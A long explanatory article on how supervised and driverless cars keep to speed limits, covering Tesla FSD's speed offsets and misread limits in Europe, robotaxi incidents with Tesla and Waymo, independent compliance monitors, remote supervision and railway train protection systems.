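A Tesla using FSD in Europe can exceed the speed limit because its driver has asked it to, because the traffic around it is faster, or because it is using the wrong limit.

The driver can set a speed offset, which raises the car's maximum speed by a chosen percentage above the limit it has detected. When RDW approved the system, the offset could be as high as 50 per cent. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's defence is that the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved an update in November that cut the maximum offset to 10 per cent.

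| Limit the car detects | Maximum speed with a 50% offset | Maximum speed with a 10% offset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h |

The reduction matters most to pedestrians. If a driver takes one second to react and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in about 13 metres from 30 km/h, 15 metres from 33 km/h and 24 metres from 45 km/h. The offset also now resets to zero each time the car starts, so the driver has to choose it again for every trip. This reset may tempt fewer people to speed than the fixed margin on New York's limiters, which drivers used as much as before.

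"Contextual max speed" changes the car's maximum speed according to what the cameras detect, without the driver entering a number. ETSC says that this can include the speed of other vehicles. A Tesla among cars doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone could therefore speed up to match them. UA.News reports that some other speed functions are now off by default as part of the November update, but RDW did not name them.

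Outside Europe, Tesla replaced the driver's numerical speed offset in version 14 of FSD with profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. A reviewer for Electrek complained that he could no longer tell the car how far above the limit he was comfortable going.

His complaint was about comfort, but the change also affects supervision, because a driver can recognise a mistake only if she knows what the car is supposed to do. If she has set the offset to zero and sees 40 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, she knows something is wrong. If she has chosen "Standard", or lets the car follow the traffic, 40 km/h may be an error or what Tesla intended.

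### Three days of testing around Brussels

Reducing the offset doesn't help when the car detects the wrong speed limit. If it detects a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, it can travel at 50 km/h with no offset and at 55 km/h with the new maximum offset.

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches that the group tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h, according to Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026).

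The screen often showed a limit of 50 km/h while also showing that the car had recognised the 30 km/h sign. Johanna.be compared the display to a passenger who tells the driver in almost every 30 km/h zone that she may drive at 50.

The driver had not asked the car to speed. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, ETSC pointed out that the group used neither the speed offset nor contextual max speed. An average of 44 km/h is what one would expect from a car keeping carefully to a 50 km/h limit, so the fault probably lay in how the car chose between the sign and another source, such as its map.

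Johanna.be is an advocacy group, and it chose the roads. Four hundred kilometres in one area is also a small sample, and the uncertainty depends on how many separate stretches the group counted. If, for example, the car sped on 11 of 20 stretches, the true share on similar roads could plausibly be 32 to 77 per cent, compared with 48 to 62 per cent if it sped on 110 of 200. Either way, the error was common on the roads tested. In Tesla's favour, the group found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, though it also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is illegal.

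In an Australian trial, researchers who drove a Tesla with FSD for 100 days had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time where a limit applied only at certain hours, as in school zones, according to the University of Queensland (2026). In one case the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, when it no longer applied.

Tesla's own tests gave a different result. In 2025 its safety drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes in six European cities, and FSD passed 649 of 652 tests in school zones and 3,471 of 3,539 at digital speed signs. The software and roads differed from those in Australia, which may explain part of the gap, but the scoring could too. A test counted as a failure only if the safety driver intervened, so if the car exceeded a limit and the driver didn't notice, Tesla recorded a pass. The drivers also repeated each route between 32 and 184 times, so the 652 tests may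 cover only a handful of school zones.

Neither the Belgian nor the Tesla results show how often an ordinary owner would have corrected the car. Johanna.be's testers wanted to see what the car would do, so they presumably let it carry on. A customer might have braked in many of those zones, and regulators who rely on drivers to do so need to know how often they would.

### The Flemish ministry's reply

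Xavier Lesenne, spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, told Reuters that FSD is a learning system that adapts over time. He said the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible" and must be ready to intervene if the system makes an error or misapplies a traffic rule. He added that Tesla's data showed significant potential to prevent accidents.

This reply is consistent with how Tesla and the regulators classify the system. Regulators did not require FSD to be error-free before approving it, and a driver who brakes at the 30 km/h sign stays within the law whatever the screen shows. Tesla also warns drivers in its manual not to rely solely on the system for speed limits. But the ministry's statement only establishes who has to correct an error, not how often that person does so. Future software improvements also don't help a driver who has to decide today which displayed limits are wrong.

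A car that sometimes speeds could still be safer overall. Tesla reports that cars using FSD in North America had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. These figures are useful because they cover the car and its supervisor together. But Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose when to use FSD, and that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather or time of day. If people turn FSD off in heavy rain or around roadworks, the miles driven with it will look safer than manual driving even if the system does not improve safety.

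There is much less evidence from Europe. Tesla's test cars drove about one million miles there using FSD, without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. Tesla reports that manually driven Teslas in Europe have between 0.5 minor collisions per million miles on motorways and 1.9 on local streets. At those rates, manual driving over the same distance and mix of roads would produce about 0.8 collisions on average, with a 45 per cent chance of none. The same fleet had no collisions in almost two million miles of manual driving. The European record is therefore compatible with FSD being safer than a human driver, equally safe or somewhat more dangerous.

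ETSC argued in a letter to transport ministers that no independent research has shown that this kind of assistance makes roads safer than the crash-avoidance equipment EU law already requires. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that delaying FSD "will cost lives". He would be right if the North American figures reflected the system's effect rather than where people use it, but Tesla's comparison can't separate the two.

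### Does matching the traffic excuse speeding?

Reuters reports that Tesla released a study in September 2026 concluding that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and travel at the speed of surrounding traffic. An analysis in the *Article 39* collection supports the same conclusion.

Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test fleet. In every sample, the software had raised the car's maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. After Tesla excluded slow traffic, 680 samples remained. The car was faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it in only 12 of these samples (1.8 per cent), and it was never faster than all of those vehicles.

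This is fairly good evidence that FSD does not drive much faster than other traffic when it exceeds a limit. It can't show how often FSD exceeds one, because Tesla selected only moments when the car was already speeding. The published results also compare the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, not with the limit, so a Tesla doing 60 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would count as a success if the cars around it were doing 62.

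Tesla has a better argument for the function itself. The detected limit is sometimes too low, and a car that obeys it in fast traffic may endanger the cars behind it. Other drivers' speed is then useful evidence that the detected limit is wrong.

The speed of traffic is better evidence that the car has detected the wrong limit when the gap between the two is large. Suppose that on 5 per cent of the roads where the car detects 30 km/h, the limit is really 50. Suppose also that traffic travels at about 50 on 90 per cent of these misread roads and on 30 per cent of the roads where the limit really is 30. A car that detects 30 and meets traffic travelling at about 50 then has the wrong limit only 14 per cent of the time. In the other 86 per cent of cases, it would be speeding if it matched the traffic. But if the car detects 50 km/h on a motorway where everyone is doing 110, the detected limit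 is almost certainly wrong, since hardly anyone drives at more than twice the limit. Tesla could defend contextual max speed more easily if it worked only with gaps of that size.

ETSC takes a similar position. It accepts that a car may use road layout, markings and signs to work out the speed limit, but objects to using the speed of other vehicles, because their drivers may be speeding.

### The objection under UN rules

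ETSC also argues that the speed offset is illegal. The EU applies UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains in charge. Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9, as quoted by Auto.cz, prohibits these systems from letting the driver set a default offset that would raise the maximum speed above the speed limit the system has determined. An Article 39 approval can exempt a car only from the rules that the approval covers. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC called on governments to reject both speed functions, though not the whole system.

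Mannes reports in *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD* that, according to ETSC, Tesla had not asked for an exemption for the offset. Neither Tesla nor RDW immediately replied to her questions. Tesla's own summary of its application supports ETSC's claim. It lists five requests for exemption, including ones for hands-free driving and cornering forces. The last would let the car drive at an appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic even above the detected limit, which describes contextual max speed. None of the five mentions an offset that the driver sets.

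The November update weakens the objection but does not remove it, because an offset of 10 per cent still takes the car above the limit. Tesla could reply that the rule forbids only a default offset, and that one that resets to zero at every start is no longer a default. That reading is possible, but it would allow an offset of any size as long as the driver chose it each time, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule.

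Sweden's transport administration objected more broadly, writing in a letter of 30 April that letting automated systems regularly exceed legal limits "risks undermining the legal framework and the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation". It recommended voting against FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed them. This objection is about what governments should permit, and it would hold even if every driver who used an offset were fully alert.

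### No vote on 6 October

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Tesla had pointed to 6 October 2026 as a possible date for the vote, but it did not take place. UNN reports that the draft agenda for that day's committee meeting set aside only 25 minutes to continue the discussion.

The committee then moved its next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote on 15 December as only a possibility.

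Seven countries with about 12 per cent of the EU's population had approved or recognised the system by September. Italy's decision raised that share considerably, and Germany's transport minister supports fast approval across the EU, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*. But a country that allows FSD on its own roads need not vote for EU-wide approval. Estonia still had not decided how to vote after recognising the Dutch approval. If the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will end too, according to the Danish road authority.

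### What responsibility can change

A driver knows when she sets a speed offset, so the prospect of a fine gives her a reason to leave it at zero.

Holding the driver responsible is less likely to prevent speeding when the screen shows the wrong limit. Suppose a Tesla is doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and the screen shows a limit of 50. A driver who missed the sign and checks the screen because she could be fined will wrongly conclude that she is 6 km/h under the limit.

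Suppose a driver notices the sign at 80 per cent of the 30 km/h zones she enters. The table shows how often she remains unaware of the limit, depending on how often she checks the screen after missing a sign.

| How often she checks the screen after missing a sign | Unaware of the limit if the screen is right | Unaware of the limit if the screen is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% of zones | 20% of zones |
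| Half the time | 10% of zones | 20% of zones |
| Always | 0% of zones | 20% of zones |

Checking the screen more carefully helps a driver keep to the limit only when the screen shows the right one. The figures in the last column may even be too low, because a driver who saw the sign might doubt her memory when the car displays a different limit. To do better, she has to watch for signs and ignore the displayed limit. A driver who has learned that the display is unreliable may well do this, but she is then keeping to the limit without the car's help.

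Fines and lawsuits can still improve the display if they fall on someone who can correct it. A driver who pays a speeding fine can't change Tesla's software, and if she bears all the responsibility, Tesla has less reason to fix errors in the display. Europe already sets a minimum accuracy for intelligent speed assistance, and a regulator could do the same for the speed limits that supervised driving systems follow.

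RDW could also find out how well drivers make up for the error. It says it continues to monitor FSD on the road, so it could ask Tesla for anonymous records of cars entering 30 km/h zones on an official map. For each entry, the records would need to show the displayed limit, the car's speed and whether the driver slowed it within, say, five seconds. If each of 70,000 customers entered one such zone a day, a week would provide almost half a million entries. RDW could then take the cases where the car was speeding and compare drivers who saw the correct limit with those who saw 50 km/h. If both groups slowed the car equally often, the Flemish ministry would have good reason to rely on the driver, but if those who saw 50 km/h rarely slowed down, making them 100 per cent responsible would not have kept the car within its limit.

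## Who checks the limit when nobody is driving?

When a supervised car applies a 50 km/h limit in a 30 km/h zone, a driver who has seen the sign can still brake. A driverless car has nobody in it to do that. The same software may look up the limit, measure the car's speed, compare the two and work the brakes. Removing the supervisor therefore removes a check, and automatic enforcement doesn't replace it unless the company's engineers build it.

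Driving software obeys a speed limit by keeping the car at or below the number it has stored. If the map gives 50 km/h on a street where the sign shows 30, the software will drive at 50 and find no breach, because it compares the car's speed with the stored limit. An independent check finds the limit and measures the speed by other means, so it can slow the car if the driving software gets either of them wrong.

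Positive train control (PTC) works well as a check on a human driver partly because the driver gets the speed limit from signs and memory, while PTC gets it from a database. If a second computer drove the train using the same database, PTC would still catch a failure to brake, but neither computer would detect an incorrect speed limit in the database.

Suppose driving software gets the limit wrong in one zone in 1,000, and a separate check misses 1 per cent of those errors. If the two fail independently, the car breaks the limit in one zone in 100,000. But if half of the errors come from a map that the check also uses, the check misses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest, so the car breaks the limit in about one zone in 2,000.

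### Tesla's robotaxis in Texas

Tesla opened a paid robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and employees, called safety monitors, riding in them to supervise the automation. Within days, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla about videos of the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). One video showed a car driving briefly in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. AutoGuide's *Safety Regulators Already Looking At Tesla Robotaxi Driving Standards* says other videos showed cars exceeding the posted limit in residential areas. A complaint to NHTSA, reproduced in VehicleFlaws' *2026 TESLA ROBOTAXI (MODEL Y)*, alleges a speed of about 39 mph in a 30 mph zone.

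The videos don't show whether the safety monitors noticed the speed or what Tesla had told them to do about it. If Tesla let the cars go a little over the limit, as it does with customers' cars, a monitor had no reason to intervene. The videos are therefore poor evidence about how well people can supervise, but they suggest that having an employee aboard did not keep every car within the limit.

No federal official had tested beforehand whether Tesla's robotaxis kept to speed limits. Fortune (2025) reported that NHTSA does not approve vehicle systems in advance but follows up on possible defects. The agency asked Tesla how many cars it was running, but Tesla requested confidentiality and there is no public version of its answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

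In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The agency opened a file on it, DP26010, on 9 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents, one from a complaint and three from social media reports, with no crashes or injuries. The agency estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles, made up of Model Y cars and Cybercabs. The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals.

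NHTSA is reviewing the petition and has not found that the cars sped. It has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, so the deadline is around 21 January 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Granting it would start a formal investigation, which could end in a recall.

Four incidents among 1,000 vehicles don't tell us the failure rate. Lambert suspects that NHTSA counted the vehicles Tesla had registered in Texas, many of which may not be in service, and Transport Topics put the fleet there at fewer than 100 in July. The rate also depends less on the number of vehicles than on how many times they drove through an active school zone. Suppose 100 cars each did so twice every school day, or 4,000 times in four weeks. Four breaches would be a rate of one in 1,000 passes, but if bystanders filmed only one breach in 100,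 the actual rate would be one in ten.

NHTSA could determine whether the allegation is true by comparing Tesla's records with the hours when each school's lower limit applied, provided the records include each car's speed and position. It would also need those hours to assess the videos, since driving at 30 mph outside a school may be legal at noon but illegal at three o'clock. In an Australian trial, a supervised Tesla often got such part-time limits wrong, which makes the allegation more plausible, although the software and signs were different.

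If the allegation is true, it is clearer who has to correct the problem than with a supervised Tesla, where a customer can choose a fast driving profile and remains responsible for the car. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, Tesla's system alone sets the speed, according to the news site Infobae, which cites Electrek. *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Tesla still uses safety monitors in some cases. But a passenger who notices the speed in a Cybercab has no brake pedal.

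### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Like a school-zone limit, this rule applies only while a signal is on. It is harder for a machine to follow, because a map can show where the school zones are but not where a bus will stop. The car has to recognise the bus, the lights and the arm each time.

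The Austin school district reported about 20 illegal passes by Waymo's driverless cars. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The remedy was new software. NHTSA and later the NTSB opened investigations.

Crash statistics would not have revealed this problem. An opinion article in Streetsblog cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. That count does not include a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child. The low crash rate is therefore good evidence that the cars avoid collisions, but much weaker evidence that they obey rules whose breach seldom causes one.

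The 20 passes also can't show whether Waymo's cars were worse than people at stopping for buses. That would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered, and how many stopped buses human drivers encountered and passed on the same roads.

### A monitor that checks the driving software

A compliance monitor is a program, separate from the driving software, that compares what a car does with what the law requires. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, built one for Chinese traffic law. Their method has five steps:

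1. A language model attaches conditions to each of 310 legal provisions, choosing from a list of 227 such as "crosswalk" or "T-intersection".
2. The system works out which conditions are present around the car.
3. It selects the provisions whose conditions are all present.
4. The language model turns these provisions into things the car must do and things it must not do.
5. The monitor compares the paths of the car and the traffic around it with these requirements, and reports any violation.

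The monitor does not brake, so it detects breaches without enforcing anything.

Jian and colleagues put it in the boots of 20 automated cars from research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, in 15 situations designed to provoke violations. Of the cars' driving systems, 85 per cent made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing a double solid line, and more than half failed to give way.

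The test shows that software that drives well enough to enter a competition can still break rules that a separate program can detect. The main failures concerned lane markings and right of way, not speed. These shares don't show how often driverless taxis break the law, because the cars were research systems in unusually difficult situations.

Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported, but the researchers don't say how many it missed. The virtual traffic also made detection easier, because the monitor received the exact position of every simulated vehicle. On an ordinary road it would need its own sensors, because if it used the car's list of nearby signs and vehicles, it would miss whatever the car missed.

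This monitor would need to match laws to situations more accurately before it could enforce them. In a separate test, the language model found about 95 per cent of the conditions that the researchers had attached to the provisions by hand, but nearly a quarter of the conditions it chose were wrong. The system selects a provision only when all its conditions are present, so one wrong condition can make it miss a law that applies. If the model attached "intersection" to a speed limit for roadworks, the monitor would not apply that limit to roadworks away from intersections. A missing condition makes a law apply too widely, so a monitor that controlled the brakes might slow the car for no reason.

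Jian and colleagues also used their method to add legal requirements to maps of more than 1,500 km of road, for driving software to follow. A company could use both the maps and the monitor, but any law that the language model had misread would then be wrong in both. To keep the check independent, it would be better to have different people write the monitor's rules, at least for the few limits where a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

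### What a handover at 40 km/h assumes

A monitor can be much simpler if it ignores the posted limit and enforces one fixed maximum. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a module in a test vehicle from Route 25, a Portuguese research project. The module measures the vehicle's speed, the angle of its steering wheel and how quickly that angle changes. It switches off the automated driving and warns the safety driver if the speed exceeds 40 km/h, or if the wheel turns more than 175 degrees at over 25.2 km/h.

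The module needs no map or camera to enforce its speed limit, so it can't misread a sign. But a vehicle doing 39 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would not trigger it, so the module protects against a gross failure of the driving software rather than ordinary speeding.

Its response also depends on the driver, because the listed response switches off the automation but doesn't apply the brakes. She has to hear the warning, understand that she now controls the speed, and brake. In one simulator study, drivers took 3.5 seconds to respond to an unexpected failure. At 40 km/h the vehicle covers 11 metres each second, or 39 metres in that time.

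This assumption is reasonable for a safety driver on a closed test road, where the project ran its trials in daylight and without other traffic. It is much less reasonable for the eventual customer, because the system is Level 3, which means that the person at the wheel need not watch the road but must take over when alerted. She may be reading when the car goes too fast and she has to take over.

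Sirgabsou and colleagues had engineers from the project look for ways the module could distress or confuse a driver. The engineers listed sudden disengagement as a hazard because it could surprise and stress the driver, and proposed that the system warn the driver first. This is sensible, but the warning is difficult to time when the system disengages at a fixed speed. If the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² and the driver needs three seconds' notice, the warning has to come at about 29 km/h, so she would hear it nearly every time the vehicle accelerated normally to 35 km/h. The exercise tested a method of analysis and did not measure how drivers reacted.

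A driverless car has no driver to take over when the automated system hands back control. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes a crash in which software errors switched off the automated driving in a car run by Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, and the car quickly hit barriers in the road. A monitor therefore has to slow the car itself, and something must keep steering while it does. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² takes less than three seconds and about 31 metres. The monitor would need its own connection to the brakes, much as the separate system that monitors a factory robot can stop it without going through the robot's controller.

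### Remote staff and how many machines they watch

Companies can put a person in a control room instead, but most robotaxi companies don't employ that person to watch for speeding. Hans and Walter distinguish three kinds of remote work, which differ in who would notice that a vehicle had broken a limit and what that person could do about it.

| Role | Who would notice a broken speed limit | What the person can do while the car is moving |
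|---|---|---|
| Remote monitor | The monitor, if she is watching that car | Send general commands, but not steer or brake |
| Remote assistant | Usually the car, which has to request help | Very little, because the car normally stops first |
| Remote driver | The driver, once she has taken over | Steer and brake |

Remote assistance works badly as a check on speed, because a car that has misread a limit won't stop and request help. A remote driver can take over a moving car, but she still needs a reason to do so. Some designs also check her commands, and automatic braking overrides her if she steers towards a collision.

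The number of machines per person depends on the person's job. If each car needs two minutes of help an hour, one assistant could serve 15 cars and be busy half the time. That would be efficient for answering requests but very poor for noticing breaches. The next table extends the earlier example of a supervisor who looks at each machine in turn for three seconds. It shows the average distance a machine travels after it starts to go wrong and before she looks at it. The machine travels further while she responds. The delivery robot is hypothetical and travels on the pavement at 4 mph.

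| Machines per person | Average wait | Car at 30 mph | Delivery robot at 4 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 m | 0 m |
| 5 | 5 s | 64 m | 9 m |
| 10 | 12 s | 160 m | 22 m |
| 20 | 27 s | 360 m | 48 m |

It may be acceptable for one supervisor to watch ten light robots moving at walking speed, because they can do less harm and stop almost at once. But a robot that travels 22 metres along a busy pavement before the supervisor looks at it could pass many people, so it also needs to be able to stop automatically.

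A company can avoid much of this problem by limiting the vehicle's top speed. NHTSA is considering an application from Robomart to run a driverless vehicle in the "low-speed" class, which US rules restrict to 25 mph. Such a vehicle can't break a 30 mph limit, whatever limit its map shows, but it can still break a 20 mph limit outside a school.

A remote team that is large enough on a normal day can also be overwhelmed when one event makes the whole fleet ask for help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions with dead traffic lights while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). If 20 cars call one assistant at the same time and each call takes a minute, the last car waits 19 minutes.

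California now sets licensing and training standards for remote staff and requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. That response time will help a firefighter when a robotaxi is blocking the way, but it is too slow to enforce a speed limit, because a car at 30 mph travels about 400 metres in that time.

### California's notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer in the state has been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" after seeing a driverless car commit an alleged traffic violation. The officer may also tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming, according to *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor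 Vehicles.

The company has to report the details of the incident to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases. The Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* explains that the DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company must correct. If the company can't correct the fault or keeps repeating it, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit. The DMV can also limit the fleet's size, speed or operating area.

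None of this stops the car while it is speeding. A robotaxi doing 35 mph crosses a 300-metre school zone in 19 seconds, and the company has up to three days to send its report. The notice may prevent the next breach, but during this one the children outside the school had to rely on the car's brakes.

A notice can still do more good than an ordinary speeding ticket if it leads to a software correction, because that changes every car in the fleet rather than one driver's behaviour at most. Newser's *California Will Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*, citing the Mercury News, reports that the notices carry no fines or licence points. Critics think the rules are too weak, but Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that a fine of several hundred dollars would matter to a large technology company. He expects the record of violations to matter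 more, because the DMV can act on a pattern.

That record will show common errors much better than rare ones. Suppose police see one violation in 1,000. If a software fault makes a fleet break school-zone limits 1,000 times a day, police will issue about one notice a day, and the DMV will soon see the pattern. If the fault causes only one violation a day, the first notice will take nearly three years on average.

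Waymo's record on California's freeways shows that a correction can also fail. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled its whole fleet of almost 3,900 vehicles. It wrote in its recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), that the cars "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". The cars began returning to freeways in July with new software. On 5 November, three of them entered another closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame.

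The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. The officer served as an independent check, but he could act in time only because he was already there in a car.

On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The ban is much stronger than a notice because it prevents further freeway incursions instead of recording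 them. A limit on where cars drive is also easier to enforce from outside than a speed limit, since anyone who sees a driverless Waymo on a freeway knows it shouldn't be there.

Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That evidence would show that the driving software obeys the limits it recognises. The DMV could also ask what happens when the software misses a limit. To find out, Waymo could switch off construction-zone detection in a car on a closed road, send it towards a row of cones at 65 mph, and see whether anything else slows it down.

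## How well does automatic enforcement work, and how does it fail?

A test on a closed road can show whether an independent check slows a vehicle, but it takes years of service to measure how many accidents the check prevents. Britain's railways have used the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) for more than two decades. Since December 2020, American railroads have run positive train control (PTC) on all the lines where it is required.

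### Britain after TPWS

Britain finished installing TPWS at the end of 2003. In the 11 years from 1989 to 1999, at least seven main-line collisions killed people after a driver missed a red signal. In the 16 years from 2004 to 2019, there were none. At the earlier rate, there would have been about ten such collisions in those 16 years, and the chance of none would have been far below one in 1,000.

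Other changes besides TPWS also improved safety. The regulations that required TPWS also required train companies to withdraw old coaches that crumpled badly in collisions, and the companies improved driver training over the same years. Drivers also passed fewer red signals, about 300 a year compared with roughly 600 in the late 1990s. TPWS can explain only part of that fall, because although its speed trap before the signal sometimes stops a train short of it, the equipment at the signal brakes trains that have already passed, to stop them before they reach another train's path.

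Estimates of risk separate these effects a little better. The industry estimated that the total risk from signals passed at danger fell by about 90 per cent in the decade after 2001. If the number of incidents fell by between a third and a half over that time, the average incident was only 15 to 20 per cent as risky as before. That is slightly better than planners expected when they chose TPWS, but it supports their forecast less than it seems to, because assessors give an incident a lower risk score if they think TPWS would have stopped the train.

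Train protection systems can't reliably stop a train whose wheels are sliding. At Salisbury in 2021, a train slid past a red signal with its emergency brakes on and hit another train. In 2024 a passenger died at Talerddig in Wales after a train slid past its stopping place on a line with ETCS, which checks speed continuously.

### The United States after PTC

There is less evidence from the United States because PTC is newer and the accidents it prevents were already rare. NTSB (2021) counted 154 PTC-preventable accidents since 1969, the last at Carey, Ohio, in August 2019. That is about three a year, so if PTC had no effect, the same method should give a count of about 15 for 2021 to 2025.

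Derailment from excess speed, the deadliest kind of accident, is too rare to show yet whether PTC works. Three passenger trains derailed fatally because of excess speed between 2013 and 2020, and none seems to have done so between 2021 and 2025. At the earlier rate, we would expect about two in five years, with a 15 per cent chance of none even if PTC did nothing. That rate is also probably too high, because the count starts in a year with an accident. Amtrak had fatal derailments in Montana in 2021 and Missouri in 2022, but the first involved defective track and the second a truck on a level crossing, and PTC protects against neither.

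Deciding which accidents PTC should have prevented can also be hard. The magazine Trains reports that the Federal Railroad Administration listed two collisions in 2019 as preventable. The agency's head also said that future versions of PTC should prevent rear-end collisions at restricted speed, and apparently gave one of those two as an example. In another collision of this kind, a freight train hit the back of a stopped one near Easton, Pennsylvania, in March 2024.

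Overall accident rates are a poor measure of positive train control (PTC). The Mineta Transportation Institute reports that the rate per million train-miles has fallen by 31 per cent since 2005, but that rate includes many accidents PTC isn't designed to prevent, such as those involving bad track, broken equipment or slow movements in yards. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* says that accidents due to human factors fell by nearly 20 per cent in 2025 alone. Railroads had finished installing PTC five years earlier, so that can't explain the fall. The association, which represents the railroads, partly credits more recent automation and monitoring.

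### How often PTC intervenes and fails

The most direct evidence would be a count of the accidents PTC has prevented. Railroads must report every quarter how often PTC braked a train when it was "reasonable to assume" that this prevented an accident, according to the Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024). The wording leaves railroads a lot of discretion. If PTC stops a train ten metres before a red signal, the train might otherwise have hit something, or its driver might have braked a second later.

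Railroads also report malfunctions, the number of times crews switched PTC off, and initialisation failures, in which the system doesn't start up before departure. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023 because of faults outside the locomotive, such as in the radio network or the central computers. Railroads also reported eight outages that each stopped PTC from starting on several trains.

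If American railroads run roughly 5,000 passenger trains a day, 236 failures a year is about one failure for every 7,700 trains. The total number of failures is higher, because these figures leave out faults in onboard equipment.

Failures during a journey seem to be more common. For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (2021), Hooey, Marfise and colleagues interviewed 40 drivers and conductors who had reported a PTC problem to a confidential scheme run by NASA. In the previous three months, 31 of them had had at least one failure en route that forced them to switch PTC off. One had failures every day, and the other 39 reported at least 58 between them. If each of those 39 worked 60 shifts in that time, they had about one failure every 40 shifts. The true rate is probably lower, since everyone in the sample had just reported a problem and some railroads had only recently finished installing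 the system.

PTC can also stop trains unnecessarily. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* that these stops can significantly disrupt a railroad. They mostly cause delays, but they also give crews a reason to distrust later stops.

### A missing limit: the Cambrian line, 2017

On the evening of 19 October 2017, a signalling computer for the Cambrian Coast line in Wales restarted automatically and failed to load the temporary speed restrictions. The next morning four trains ran without them. Network Rail, which owns the track, reports in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that a display wrongly showed the restrictions as loaded and ready to send to trains.

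The line was used for a British trial of ETCS. Trains received their permitted speeds by radio, and drivers read them from a screen, which had replaced the usual signals beside the track. Some of the missing restrictions were meant to slow trains before level crossings so that people had time to get clear. One train approached a crossing at 50 mph instead of 19 mph. If the railway chose 19 mph to give people 20 seconds' warning, a train at 50 mph would have given them less than eight.

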